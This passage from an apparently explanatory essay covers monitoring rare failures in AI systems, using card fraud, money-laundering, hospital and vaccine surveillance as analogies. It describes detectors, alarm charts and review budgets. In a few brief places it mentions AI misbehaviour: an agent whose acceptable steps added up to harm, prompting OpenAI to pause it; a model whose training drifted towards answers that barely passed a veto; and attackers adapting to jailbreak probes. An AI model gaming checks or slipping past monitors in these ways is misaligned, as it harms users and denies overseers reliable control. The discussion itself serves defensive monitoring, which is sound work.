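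But the organisers could replace a merchant, and the fake websites seem to have operated only briefly, so a processor might have identified each merchant after it had done most of its damage. The details that the merchants shared were harder to replace. Debit cards linked to the 16 companies' bank accounts had paid for the merchants' web addresses, phone services and virtual offices, and the merchants' toll-free numbers forwarded to a mobile number registered in Belarus. Grouping merchants by any of these details would have connected shops that looked unrelated, although probably no single firm held all the records.

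The FTC had to show a "substantial" injury under the law, and it argued that a small harm can be substantial when it affects many people. The court froze the defendants' assets and ordered them to stop until it had decided the case. The FTC noted in its announcement that a complaint is not a ruling that anyone has broken the law. The FTC had not yet identified the organisers.

A more recent European case was similar but larger. According to Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, three networks allegedly used stolen card details to set up fake online subscriptions between 2016 and 2021. They kept monthly payments below €50 to avoid suspicion and took at least €300 million. The Record reports over 4.3 million cardholders, or about €70 each.

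These payments recurred, so a running total for each cardholder might have revealed some of them. Payment companies were better placed to see the whole pattern, but five of the 18 people arrested were from four German payment providers, and investigators suspect those five of helping the networks. Running totals are therefore of limited use if only people who profit from the payments can see them.

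### Why ignoring a small payment can be rational

Investigating costs money, so it can make sense to let a suspicious small payment through. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive a rule for this from a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to an investigator. An order should pass if its probability of fraud is below

1 − (v × d − c) / (v × (m + d) + f),

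where v is the order's value, d is the share of that value lost if the order is fraudulent, m is the profit margin, c is the cost of an investigation and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer.

Suppose the margin is 10%, a fraudulent order loses 90% of its value, an investigation costs $5 and annoying a customer costs $20 (these figures are invented). A $500 order should go to an investigator if the chance of fraud is above 14%, and a $10 order if it is above 87%. For a $5 order, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, so the order should pass even if it is certainly fraudulent.

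That is right for a single order, because nobody should spend $5 to save $4.50, but wrong when thousands of such orders come from the same source and one investigation could stop them all. If 1,000 linked orders of $5 count as one case worth $5,000, and the other costs stay the same, the formula justifies even a $500 investigation once the chance of fraud is above about 20%. However, it is difficult to know that the orders are linked.

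### Structuring, and testing below the alert line

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Structuring means splitting a larger sum into deposits that each stay under such a threshold. When several people make the deposits or transfers, it is often called smurfing. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) cites research from 1989 describing the practice as a consequence of the reporting rule. In one typical pattern, money leaves one account, passes through several money mules and comes together again at its destination.

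The obvious response is to add up each customer's deposits over a week or a month, and then across linked accounts. Four deposits of $9,000 are each below the threshold but total $36,000. *Network Analysis of Global Banking Systems and Detection of Suspicious Transactions* (2025) uses anonymised data from the Dutch bank Rabobank. The aim is to search millions of transactions for transfers below $10,000 that pass through different accounts and return a similar amount to the original owner. The researchers caution that finding such a set does not confirm money laundering. A shop with steady takings may also legitimately make many similar deposits.

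Totals need an alert line too, and any line will miss something. Banks can find out how much by testing a sample of cases just below it:

1. Take the cases that came closest to triggering an alert without doing so.
2. Draw a random sample of them.
3. Have investigators review the sample as if the cases were real alerts, preferably mixed with real ones so that nobody knows which is which.
4. Compare the share that proves suspicious with the share among real alerts, and lower the line if too many are being missed.

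Suppose a bank investigates every case with a risk score of 80 or more. In one month this produces 1,000 alerts, of which 300 (30%) prove suspicious. Another 4,000 cases score between 70 and 79. Investigators review 200 of these and find that 24 are suspicious, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. This band contains an estimated 480 suspicious cases, probably between 330 and 690. Cases in the band are less than half as likely to be suspicious as alerts, but the bank misses more suspicious cases there than it catches from its alerts.

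Lowering the line to 70 would mean about eight reviews for each suspicious case found, compared with just over three now. If the bank couldn't handle 4,000 more reviews, it could test narrower bands to see how far it is worth lowering the line.

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes how U.S. Bank ran this test. The bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, and from 2007 to April 2012 it tested cases just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to notify the authorities. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

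A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that suppressed alerts had kept the bank from reporting over $318 million in suspicious activity. The bank filed 1,528 late reports as a result. In 2018 FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other violations.

Another of the bank's rules was especially unsuited to catching repeated small amounts. Once an account had triggered an alert, it could not trigger another for 90 days, no matter how suspicious its activity became. Across three of the bank's monitoring queries that were checked, the rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that would have been productive. The rule discarded evidence of repetition, which is often the best sign that something is wrong in a low-capacity channel.

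Testing just below the line also misses cases far below it. A bank that sampled only charges between $9 and $10 might have found some of API Trade's, but it would have missed those for 25 cents. Some of the sample should therefore come from the whole range.

### What fraud data show about grouping weak clues

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) covers two fraud incidents at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company. In the first, in late 2025, thousands of fake passenger accounts used promotion codes to pay for fictitious trips with drivers who were part of the scheme. Many honest passengers also use promotion codes, and on one day at the height of the fraud, only about 16% of promotion-code users were confirmed fraudsters.

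He and Loh counted the codes by driver instead. For a driver with t trips, of which s used a code, they calculated

adjusted share = (s + M × p) / (t + M)

z = (adjusted share − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t),

where p is the share of all trips that used a code and M is the average number of trips per driver. The first line is the partial pooling used for small groups, which stops a driver with very few trips from looking extreme. Suppose p is 10% and M is 100. A driver with two trips, both paid for with codes, has a z of 0.08. A driver with 1,000 trips, 900 of them with codes, has a z of about 77. In tests on periods without an attack, scores never rose above about 30, so He and Loh recommend an alert line of 40.

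On the sampled day, 59 drivers were above that threshold, and 94% of the 3,196 users flagged through them were confirmed fraudsters. The flagged users included 90% of the known fraudsters who had used a code. Investigators would have had to review 59 drivers instead of more than 20,000 individual users.

Most of this improvement came from changing what was counted. When He and Loh re-analysed the two incidents, ranking drivers or merchants by their number of suspicious users picked out the same ones as the formula at that cutoff. The formula mattered more in a test on public data with artificial fraud, where 92% of the users it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 57% for the simple count.

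He and Loh give an economic reason why such grouping works. Fake accounts are cheap to create in large numbers, but recruiting each person or business that can receive the money takes effort. API Trade fits this explanation fairly well, since the money from over a million cards went through companies that about 14 people had formed. Grouping works much less well against rare, scattered fraud with no common collection point.

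Clues about one payment are also more useful alongside the same customer's earlier payments. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, including 813 frauds, over nine weeks. They compared language models with CatBoost, a widely used type of model that they trained on past cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 22 percentage points lower than CatBoost's when it was given only the current payment, but 5 points higher when it was also given the customer's recent history.

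In the eighth week, a coordinated burst produced 206 low-value frauds, a quarter of all those in the test. On this burst, Claude with the history had recall 38 points higher than CatBoost's. Regular retraining improved CatBoost by only 9 points, because its latest version predated the new pattern.

The same version of Claude did 16 points worse than CatBoost on a set of 55 high-value frauds, so its success with small amounts didn't carry over to large ones. After rules learned from earlier mistakes were added, it did 11 points better than CatBoost. Tan and colleagues report only differences from CatBoost, so outsiders can't tell how many frauds still got through.

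### Late labels and offenders who adapt

In Grab's second incident, attackers used stolen cards to add money to fake accounts and spent it with merchants who were part of the fraud. On one day, He and Loh's method flagged 466 users, but only 81 of them were on the police list of fraudsters, an apparent precision of 17%.

The police list had stopped growing partway through the incident. About 15 months later, the researchers checked a random 20 of the other 385 users and found that Grab had deactivated all 20 accounts, with notes consistent with payment fraud. Allowing for the small sample, He and Loh estimate that the true precision was at least 87%, five times the first figure. An operator who judged the method by the labels available at the time might well have abandoned it.

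*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period", which typically lasts days or weeks for card fraud. Some companies watch for shifts in their overall traffic in the meantime, but this is unreliable because fraudsters can change tactics while keeping their transactions statistically similar to honest ones.

When Coinbase lets a fraudulent payment through, a customer's complaint usually reveals the mistake eventually, but nothing comparable happens when it blocks a genuine payment. Tan and colleagues therefore estimate the number of wrongly blocked payments from similar ones that the system allowed. An operator who automatically stops suspicious agent tasks would have the same problem, and might do better to send a few borderline cases to a person for review.

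Offenders also respond to the line itself. Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters who "poke" around a system for weaknesses, so that fraudulent orders gather just below a fixed decision line. When Amazon's system learns from confirmed cases, it gives each one a weight of

β × e^(−α × D),

where D is the distance from the line and α and β are settings. With α at 2, for example, a case on the line counts about seven times as much as one at a distance of 1. Amazon's losses fell visibly after it introduced the system, but Butler and colleagues show this only in a smoothed graph, and they illustrate the clustering without counting it. Their account is useful as practical experience but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

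If offenders gather below the line, testing there is a good way to find them. But a clean result goes out of date, so the bank has to repeat the test, especially after it moves the line.

### Agent tasks made up of acceptable steps

An AI agent also works in many small steps, which can each be acceptable but add up to an unacceptable result, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. *PASTABench* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which risk builds up over several steps as the agent acts and its surroundings change. Judging each step in isolation misses the build-up, and judging the whole record after the task ends is too late to prevent harm.

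The benchmark contains 1,139 records of agent tasks. Each record marks the turn where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A good monitor should stop the agent before the second turn, but not so early that it interrupts normal work. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a similar change in safety testing, from judging single responses to examining everything an agent did with its tools.

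Both sources are about whole tasks. The fraud cases suggest that operators should also keep totals by account and by period, because harm can be spread over several tasks. If an agent may spend up to $50 per purchase, 200 purchases could cost $10,000. A limit of $500 per task would stop the agent after ten $50 purchases, and a monthly limit for the account would cover repeated tasks. Operators could set similar limits on the number of records an agent opens or messages it sends. These limits restrict only what someone has thought to count, so a reviewer still needs to ask whether the user would have approved the overall result.

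### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

API Trade's organisers kept their charges small on purpose. The invented assistant's refunds are small because of a fault in the tool, and nothing makes them cluster just below the $20 limit. Testing just below an alert line is therefore a less efficient way to find accidental failures, and sampling from the whole range matters more. Training can also push a model's behaviour towards a limit without anyone intending it, as when the therapy model learned from borderline answers that had passed a veto. An ordinary software fault, however, doesn't adapt to a new alert line, so a threshold that works should keep working until the system or its users change.

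Counting by driver or merchant worked at Grab because stolen money has to reach somebody. An AI system's errors usually have no common recipient, but they may share a cause, such as a tool, a software version or an instruction. Grouping errors by these possible causes is therefore more promising for an operator.

Financial losses are unusually easy to add up, but there is no agreed way to total the harm from 10,000 slightly misleading answers. A hundred small pushes towards a false belief would probably do more harm if they all reached one person than if they were spread across a hundred people. Disclosures of private information can combine in a similar way, because two details that are harmless separately may together identify someone. An operator can count such events by user and by type, but deciding how much each one matters takes judgement.

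Cardholders get a statement that lists every charge and have a formal way to dispute one, yet they contested only about 6% of API Trade's charges. Users of an AI system get no list of its errors, so an operator should expect them to report an even smaller share.

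## Setting alarms for rare events

Because users report so few of an AI system's errors, the operator has to keep looking for them. Tail monitoring means continuously watching the rarest or worst-affected parts of the traffic instead of the average. Setting up alarms for this is fairly easy, but keeping false alarms from taking up all the reviewers' time is harder.

### Why most alarms are false

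If a share θ of conversations contain a failure, and a detector has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of sound conversations, its precision is

rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ)).

For the invented assistant, θ is 0.02% across all traffic and 5% for the rare tool, so the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of under 2% overall but 83% on the rare tool. Across all traffic, it raised about 1,800 true alarms and 100,000 false ones a week, which means reviewers have to read about 56 flagged conversations to find one failure.

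Half the alarms are real when rθ equals f(1 − θ), which gives

f = rθ / (1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.0002 / 0.9998 ≈ 0.018%.

To reach that point across all the assistant's traffic, a detector can wrongly flag only about one sound conversation in 5,600. Better recall would barely loosen this limit, since even a detector that caught every failure could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000.

Some real systems come fairly close. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how AI companies screen their traffic, reports that Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month. These classifiers look for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A detector with that false-positive rate and 90% recall would raise about 5,000 false alarms a week for the assistant, and its precision would be about 26%. But a subtle mistake by the model may be harder to recognise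 than a jailbreak.

### Choosing groups and grading enough cases

A small fault is easier to see when a narrow group is measured separately. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 measurements, such as processor use, for signs that software has become less efficient. A fault that adds 0.005 percentage points to a service's processor use is barely visible in the total, but if it comes from a subroutine that accounts for 0.1% of that total, it raises the subroutine's own use by 5%.

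Each extra group also brings more grading and more false alarms, so it makes sense to start with groups where a failure would do serious harm or has happened before. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that monitors vaccines through health records, kept its list short, watching five vaccines, each for five to seven medical problems chosen in advance (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011, *Active surveillance for adverse events*).

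The operator then decides how many conversations to grade in each group. Suppose a group's normal failure rate is 0.01%, and the operator wants to notice quickly if it jumps to 5%. Grading 93 random conversations a week gives a 95% chance of finding at least two failures after the jump. A group still at its normal rate would produce two or more failures in only about one week in 23,000, so two is a good alarm level. If a group has fewer than 93 conversations a week, the operator can combine conversations from several weeks.

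For 1,000 groups, this means grading 93,000 conversations a week, so a language model should do the grading. If the model wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations, about 24% of sound groups will have at least two flags each week. People therefore have to reread the flagged conversations before counting them as failures. A small team could handle the roughly 930 false flags a week.

### A cheap filter and a costly check

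A fast filter can screen all the traffic and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI screens for biological misuse this way on GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier detects relevant topics, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user can see the response.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, explains why this can work so well. If the two stages make independent mistakes, the system's recall is the product of their recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. Suppose the assistant's second check also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would confirm about 1,620 of the 1,800 true alarms and 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones. Precision would rise from under 2% to 62%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

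But models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check repeated the filter's mistake on a tenth of the false alarms and judged the rest independently, about 10,900 false alarms would get through, and precision would be only 13%. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a check that differs from the filter in some important way, such as by using a model from another company or a different kind of evidence.

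The filter also limits what the whole system can catch, because the cases it discards never reach the later check. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested this on a system that finds overlays covering web pages. A filter that sent 47% of the pages to the later check missed 31% of the real overlays.

In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a fast model called Jev caught 99% of web attacks of a type missing from its training data. When a filter that used less compute screened the traffic first and sent Jev only a fifth of it, the system caught 19% of these attacks with one filter and 79% with another. A rule-based filter reached 97%. But on a set of recent attacks, the system with the rule-based filter caught 73% overall and only 29% of those that tried to bypass a login. An operator should therefore measure a filter's recall separately for each kind of failure.

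A good filter can avoid most of this loss. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations Google's Gemini already produces as it processes a prompt. The system used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low, and sent only the uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent to the language model, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks, and the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

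### Living within a review budget

Reviewers' time usually costs far more than the filter. *Escalate or Close* estimates that running Jev on ten million short requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. If the filter passes on 1% of requests, checking them costs more than filtering once each check costs more than 100 filter calls, or about 0.3 cents, which human review would easily exceed.

It is therefore best to set the thresholds according to how many cases people can read. Suppose the assistant's reviewers can read 2,000 conversations a week. If the two stages make independent mistakes, they produce about 2,620 flags, so reviewers could read the 1,800 most serious and 200 random conversations that the system didn't flag.

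If the operator spread those 200 reviews over all the traffic, the chance of finding even one missed failure would be under 1%, because the two stages miss only about 380 failures in ten million conversations. Reviewing 200 of the rare tool's unflagged conversations instead would turn up about two. If the tool developed a new fault that affected 5% of its conversations and the detector never detected it, the same number of reviews would turn up about ten.

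Human labels can also help correct automatic ones. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. The method checks the data continuously but still limits the risk of a false alarm.

### Telling a real rise from chance

Once reviewers have confirmed the failures, the operator can track their weekly number. Even when the rare tool works properly, it fails about twice a week. The broken tool's 1,000 failures would set off almost any alarm, but a rise from two to four is much harder to tell from chance.

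If failures occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. With λ failures expected, the probability of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If a group averages two events a week, seven or more will occur by chance in 0.45% of weeks, or about once in four years. An operator who sets the alarm at seven and watches 1,000 such groups would therefore get four or five false alarms a week. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real problems.

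| Alarm rule | False alarms a week across 1,000 groups | Average weeks to notice a rise from 2 to 4 | Average weeks to notice a rise from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more failures in a week | 4.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 8 or more | 1.1 | 20 | 4 |
| 9 or more | 0.2 | 47 | 6.5 |
| CUSUM of 6 or more | 2.5 | 6 | 2.6 |

The last row is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small excesses over time. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for outcomes that either happen or don't. If θ₀ is the normal failure rate and θ₁ is the rate the chart should detect, each case changes the total by

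log(θ₁/θ₀) for a failure, and log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) otherwise.

The total never goes below zero. With θ₀ at 0.01% and θ₁ at 0.02%, a failure adds 0.69 and a sound conversation subtracts 0.0001. For 20,000 conversations a week, this is equivalent to adding one for each failure and subtracting about 2.9 a week. Rounded to three, the rule becomes

new total = max(0, old total + failures − 3).

If the tool fails 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6 times in five successive weeks, the total goes 0, 2, 3, 3, 6 and sets off the alarm, although no week reached seven failures. This chart detects a doubling in failures three weeks sooner than the threshold of seven does, and raises about half as many false alarms.

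A CUSUM chart works best for the size of rise it was designed to detect. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, Davis (2013) describes a related method that could give opposite results for the same vaccine, depending on whether analysts set it to detect a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. The Vaccine Safety Datalink replaced that method with maxSPRT, which estimates the increase from the data.

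Charts of the time between events can raise an alarm before the end of the week. A g chart plots the number of cases between one failure and the next. If the rare tool normally fails once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of a second failure within 45 conversations of the first is about 0.45%. An operator could treat any gap that short as an alarm. If the tool started failing 5% of the time, the alarm would usually go off after two or three failures, or about 40 conversations. At the tool's average traffic, that would take around 20 minutes, provided someone confirmed the failures immediately.

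This speed brings false alarms. A sound group has two chances a week to set off the alarm, so 1,000 sound groups would produce about nine false alarms a week. A single gap between events is also a poor guide to small changes in their rate, so a doubling would go unnoticed for about 28 weeks on average. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a more sensitive version that measures the time until several events have occurred.

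Hospitals use g charts to track rare infections and lapses in care. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* compares a g chart with a percentage chart of the same anaesthesia data, in which 97.5% of cases met the standard, and finds that only the g chart showed the trends.

### Evidence from hospitals, vaccines and Meta

Since 2007, Imperial College London has used CUSUM charts to look for unusually high death rates in English hospitals. It checks 122 diagnoses and procedures every month. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, an alert was critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

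*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, about 90 a year. Imperial's threshold allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. Across 122 groups in each of about 150 hospital trusts, that would be about 18 false alarms a year, so chance probably explains only a fifth of the alerts. Errors in hospital records and unusual mixes of patients explain some of the others.

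The regulator pursued 154 of the 204 alerts that the researchers examined in detail. The hospitals' own reviews found care that could be improved in 69% of those cases, and in 25% they found failings that might have affected patients. But a close enough investigation may find something to improve at any hospital. Cecil and colleagues cite a study that found avoidable deaths at every hospital in its sample, and suggest comparing random case notes from hospitals with and without alerts. An AI operator can likewise compare random conversations from groups that have and have not set off an alarm.

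A faster chart would have saved little time, because hospitals received a letter a median of 15 weeks after their death rate crossed the threshold, and investigations that reviewed case notes took about a year.

In the vaccine network, ten alarms went off in three years, and nine proved false. Yih and colleagues traced the false alarms to causes such as imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and chance. The other alarm led to a change in national policy. It was evidently the one Davis describes, which showed that a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine doubled the risk of seizures compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Three false alarms a year seem acceptable for that discovery, especially since the network investigated them before telling outsiders.

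Early alarms are also based on few cases and incomplete data. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, describe an apparent fivefold rise in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, soon after the shingles vaccine Shingrix came into use. The rise did not last. Some studies in the network wait 12 weeks for records to become more complete.

Later corrections to the data can also undo an alarm. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example with four medical events, each with a one-in-three chance of falling in the period right after vaccination. All four fall in that period by chance only 1.2% of the time. If a corrected date moves one event out of the period, three remain, and at least three of four would fall there by chance 11% of the time. An AI operator could face the same problem when a reviewer overturns a single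 label.

Meta's system shows how much filtering a large service may need. On one software platform, it detected nearly four million possible changes in a month and reduced them to 217 reports. Engineers explicitly judged 70 of these reports, and 49 were real. The most effective filter, which waited to see whether a change went away, removed 99.7% of the candidates. Meta checks for large faults every half hour without this wait, while its search for very small ones includes a further six hours of data.

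### How alarms fail in practice

An alarm can miss a slow rise if its baseline rises too. Suppose a group's failures grow by 5% a week, and the alarm compares each week with the average of the previous four. After a year, failures have risen from two a week to 25, but a typical week is still only 13% above its baseline. Yoon and colleagues had a similar problem when a short spike fell in the period used for comparison, because their system often filtered out a real deterioration. They now compare patterns as well as averages, and use a separate detector for gradual changes.

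A fixed baseline solves the problem of slow growth. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used births from 2001 to 2004 to set the normal rate of poor health scores in newborns, then monitored births in 2005 against it. But fixed baselines go out of date. Davis found that seizure records had increased over the years, probably because health plans had improved their data collection. The increase made an older whooping cough vaccine look safer than its replacement until the researchers corrected for it. An operator could compare each week with both recent weeks and a fixed period, and investigate when the two comparisons give different results.

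There is less published evidence on AI systems. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes an error confined to one group of inputs that took several days to notice, and a gradual decline in a ranking system that took several weeks to notice. Standard measures stayed normal in both cases. The paper is one researcher's account and does not include the underlying data, but it is consistent with experience in other fields.

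Changing the groups after an alarm can hide a real problem or cause a false alarm. If a team renames a tool and starts a new CUSUM chart, a running total of five resets to zero. Failures can also move between groups without becoming more common. In Meta's case, 15 of the 21 confirmed false alarms came from work that had moved from one part of the code to another. Teams can guard against both by recording each group's definition, keeping the old chart running for a while after any change, and checking whether the total for related groups has also risen.

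Analysts can have good reasons to change the list. Imperial withheld alerts for some procedures after hospitals questioned the reliability of their records. However, if analysts divide the data in new ways after an alarm, any pattern they find needs a fresh test. Davis warns that requests for these new divisions can also make routine monitoring slower and more expensive.

A detector may also miss the same failures as the model it monitors, especially if both come from the same family. It can also work poorly for one group of inputs. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. If recall were 90% in English and 20% in another language, users of that language could have four times the failure rate and still produce fewer flags. Human checks of random samples from each group would reveal this, as would evidence that doesn't depend on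 a model's judgement, such as a record of the refunds a tool has paid.

Finally, too many false alarms lead engineers to distrust and ignore even correct ones, according to *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, Meta's platform had four recorded performance incidents. The monitoring system had flagged two of them, but developers did not act in time. Yoon and colleagues don't say why, and false alarms may not have been to blame, since each developer received a report only about once every four years.

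In England, the regulator pursued 79% of first alerts but only 44% of repeat alerts (those for the same condition at the same hospital within a year). Hospitals with repeat alerts were also less likely to report problems with care (52% compared with 75%). The regulator may have been right to give repeats less attention, or the hospitals may have looked less carefully the second time, but the numbers are too small to tell which.

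An operator can test its reviewers by mixing known failures into their queue and measuring what share they catch. If that share falls as the number of alarms grows, raising the alarm threshold may help them find more real failures.

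## Deciding which rare failures to act on

After reviewers confirm a failure, the operator still has to decide whether to fix it before the others on the list. A sensible ranking is based on frequency, severity, and the time and money needed for the fix. Frequency alone would put most failures that affect small groups last, while ranking by how shocking failures look could put one vivid case ahead of a thousand ordinary losses.

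### A decision procedure

An operator can work through five steps:

1. Confirm the failure on fresh cases, and have people check the labels.
2. Estimate how many cases occur each week and how many people they affect, with a range for each.
3. Judge how bad a typical case and the worst plausible case would be, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
4. Ask whether the group or its failure rate could grow.
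5. Compare the remedies by the failures they would prevent and the harm they would cause.

If the invented assistant's rare tool fails in 14 of 280 test cases, the operator can expect between about 600 and 1,600 failures a week. Deleting a file that has no backup is worse than issuing a wrong refund, because the company can correct the refund but can't restore the file. Small problems can also grow. If the operator promoted the tool until it handled 2% of conversations, weekly failures would rise from about 1,000 to 10,000. An exploit can spread faster than that once somebody posts instructions for it.

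When the damage could be severe and permanent, it makes sense to contain the failure first and confirm it afterwards. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, r the failure rate if it is, and s the number of lost good uses that would be as bad as one failure. Switching the tool off during the investigation is worthwhile if, roughly,

p × r × s > 1.

When r is 5%, a 20% chance that the problem is real is enough to justify a precaution if s is 100, and a 2% chance is enough if s is 1,000. OpenAI took this kind of precaution when it paused internal access to its long-running model.

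### The broken tool and the scattered failures

Each week, the assistant fails in 1,000 conversations that use the tool and 998 that don't. Switching off the tool would prevent the 1,000 failures, but users would also lose 19,000 conversations in which the tool would have worked, or 19 for each failure prevented. That is worthwhile if the failures delete users' files, but probably not if they only produce an ugly font.

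The other 998 failures have no switch. Suppose retraining the model would halve them, but would also make it refuse some harmless requests. If a needless refusal were as bad as a failure, the benefit would disappear once the model refused one extra conversation in 20,000. If a failure were 100 times as bad, the model could refuse up to an extra 0.5% of conversations, or about 50,000 a week, before the change did more harm than good.

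Retraining is also much harder to check than a repair to the tool. About 60 tests without a failure would rule out a 5% failure rate in the repaired tool. Showing that the rate in the remaining traffic had fallen from 0.01% to 0.005% would take about 470,000 graded conversations from each version of the model. If all the failures are equally bad, the operator should fix the tool first.

Severity can reverse that order. The tool's wrong $15 refunds cost the operator $15,000 a week. Suppose that ten of the 998 scattered failures destroy a user's only copy of some work, at an average cost of $5,000. Those ten cost $50,000 a week, so they should come first. All ten involve a deletion, a pattern that was hidden when the failures were sorted by tool instead of severity. The operator may not need to retrain the model to stop them, because the assistant could ask for confirmation before it deletes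 anything.

### A thousand people once, or fifty people twenty times

The tool's 1,000 failures could affect 1,000 people once each or 50 people 20 times each. Which is worse depends on how harm builds up when the same person is affected repeatedly. In a simple model, k failures do a person k^a units of harm, where the operator has to estimate or assume the value of a.

| How harm builds up | Value of a | 1,000 people once | 50 people 20 times |
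|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure adds the same amount | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later failures add more | 1.5 | 1,000 | about 4,500 |
| Later failures add less | 0.5 | 1,000 | about 220 |

Small financial losses are close to the first row, at least for people who can afford them. Encouraging a delusion probably belongs in the second row. Leaking someone's home address belongs in the third, because the first leak causes most of the damage.

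Research on misinformation gives some support for thinking that repetition matters. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, suggests that isolated exposures may have little practical effect and that sustained exposure may be the danger. It offers this as one possible explanation of its results, so the evidence is thin. Operators should therefore treat the value of a as an assumption, and try more than one value if their decision depends on it.

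Fifty people are also easier to contact and compensate than 1,000. But someone who has met the same fault 20 times may have stopped using the tool before anyone contacts them.

### Evidence for putting the tails first

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known recent case for concentrating on the people most exposed to a harm. Its review of studies of false and extremist content on social media found that exposure was low on average and heavily concentrated. The last column below divides each group's share of exposure by its share of people.

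| Content | Group | Share of exposure | Compared with the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% | 80 times |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% of users | 70% | 70 times |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016 to 2019 | Under 1% of US citizens | 85% | over 85 times |
| Extremist YouTube channels, July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% | 13 times |

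Large totals can make a rare problem look common. Posts by a Russian propaganda organisation reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Budak and colleagues argue that the effects of harmful content on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so harm is less likely to build up in a typical user than in someone who sees the content constantly. They want platforms to measure exposure at the extremes and to be accountable for the tools, such as subscriptions and advertising payments, that let producers of harmful content reach and profit from their audience.

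The evidence has gaps. Most of the studies rated whole websites instead of individual articles, and few had data on what people viewed inside mobile apps. Nearly all the data come from the US and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because platforms spend less on moderation there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the US.

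### Why the tails may not hold most of the harm

A study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers measured how 130 vaccine headlines changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links on Facebook's 233 million US users in early 2021. According to the health news service CIDRAP, links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. These links lowered the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user.

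Sceptical stories that nobody had flagged, many of them from mainstream news outlets, lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much as the flagged stories did. Each view of an unflagged story did less damage than a view of a flagged one, but people saw the unflagged stories far more often. A single *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died after a vaccination had more than 50 million views, about six times as many as all the flagged links together.

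These predictions come from survey answers, and people's intentions soon after reading a headline may not last. If the effects fade as quickly as Budak and colleagues believe, the real totals would be smaller for both kinds of content, though that would not necessarily change which kind did more harm.

Watts co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible, because a few people can account for most exposure to outright falsehoods while misleading stories from respectable sources do more harm in total. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand write that the debate "largely hinges on definitions". Misinformation is common under a broader definition that includes misleading headlines and false statements by politicians.

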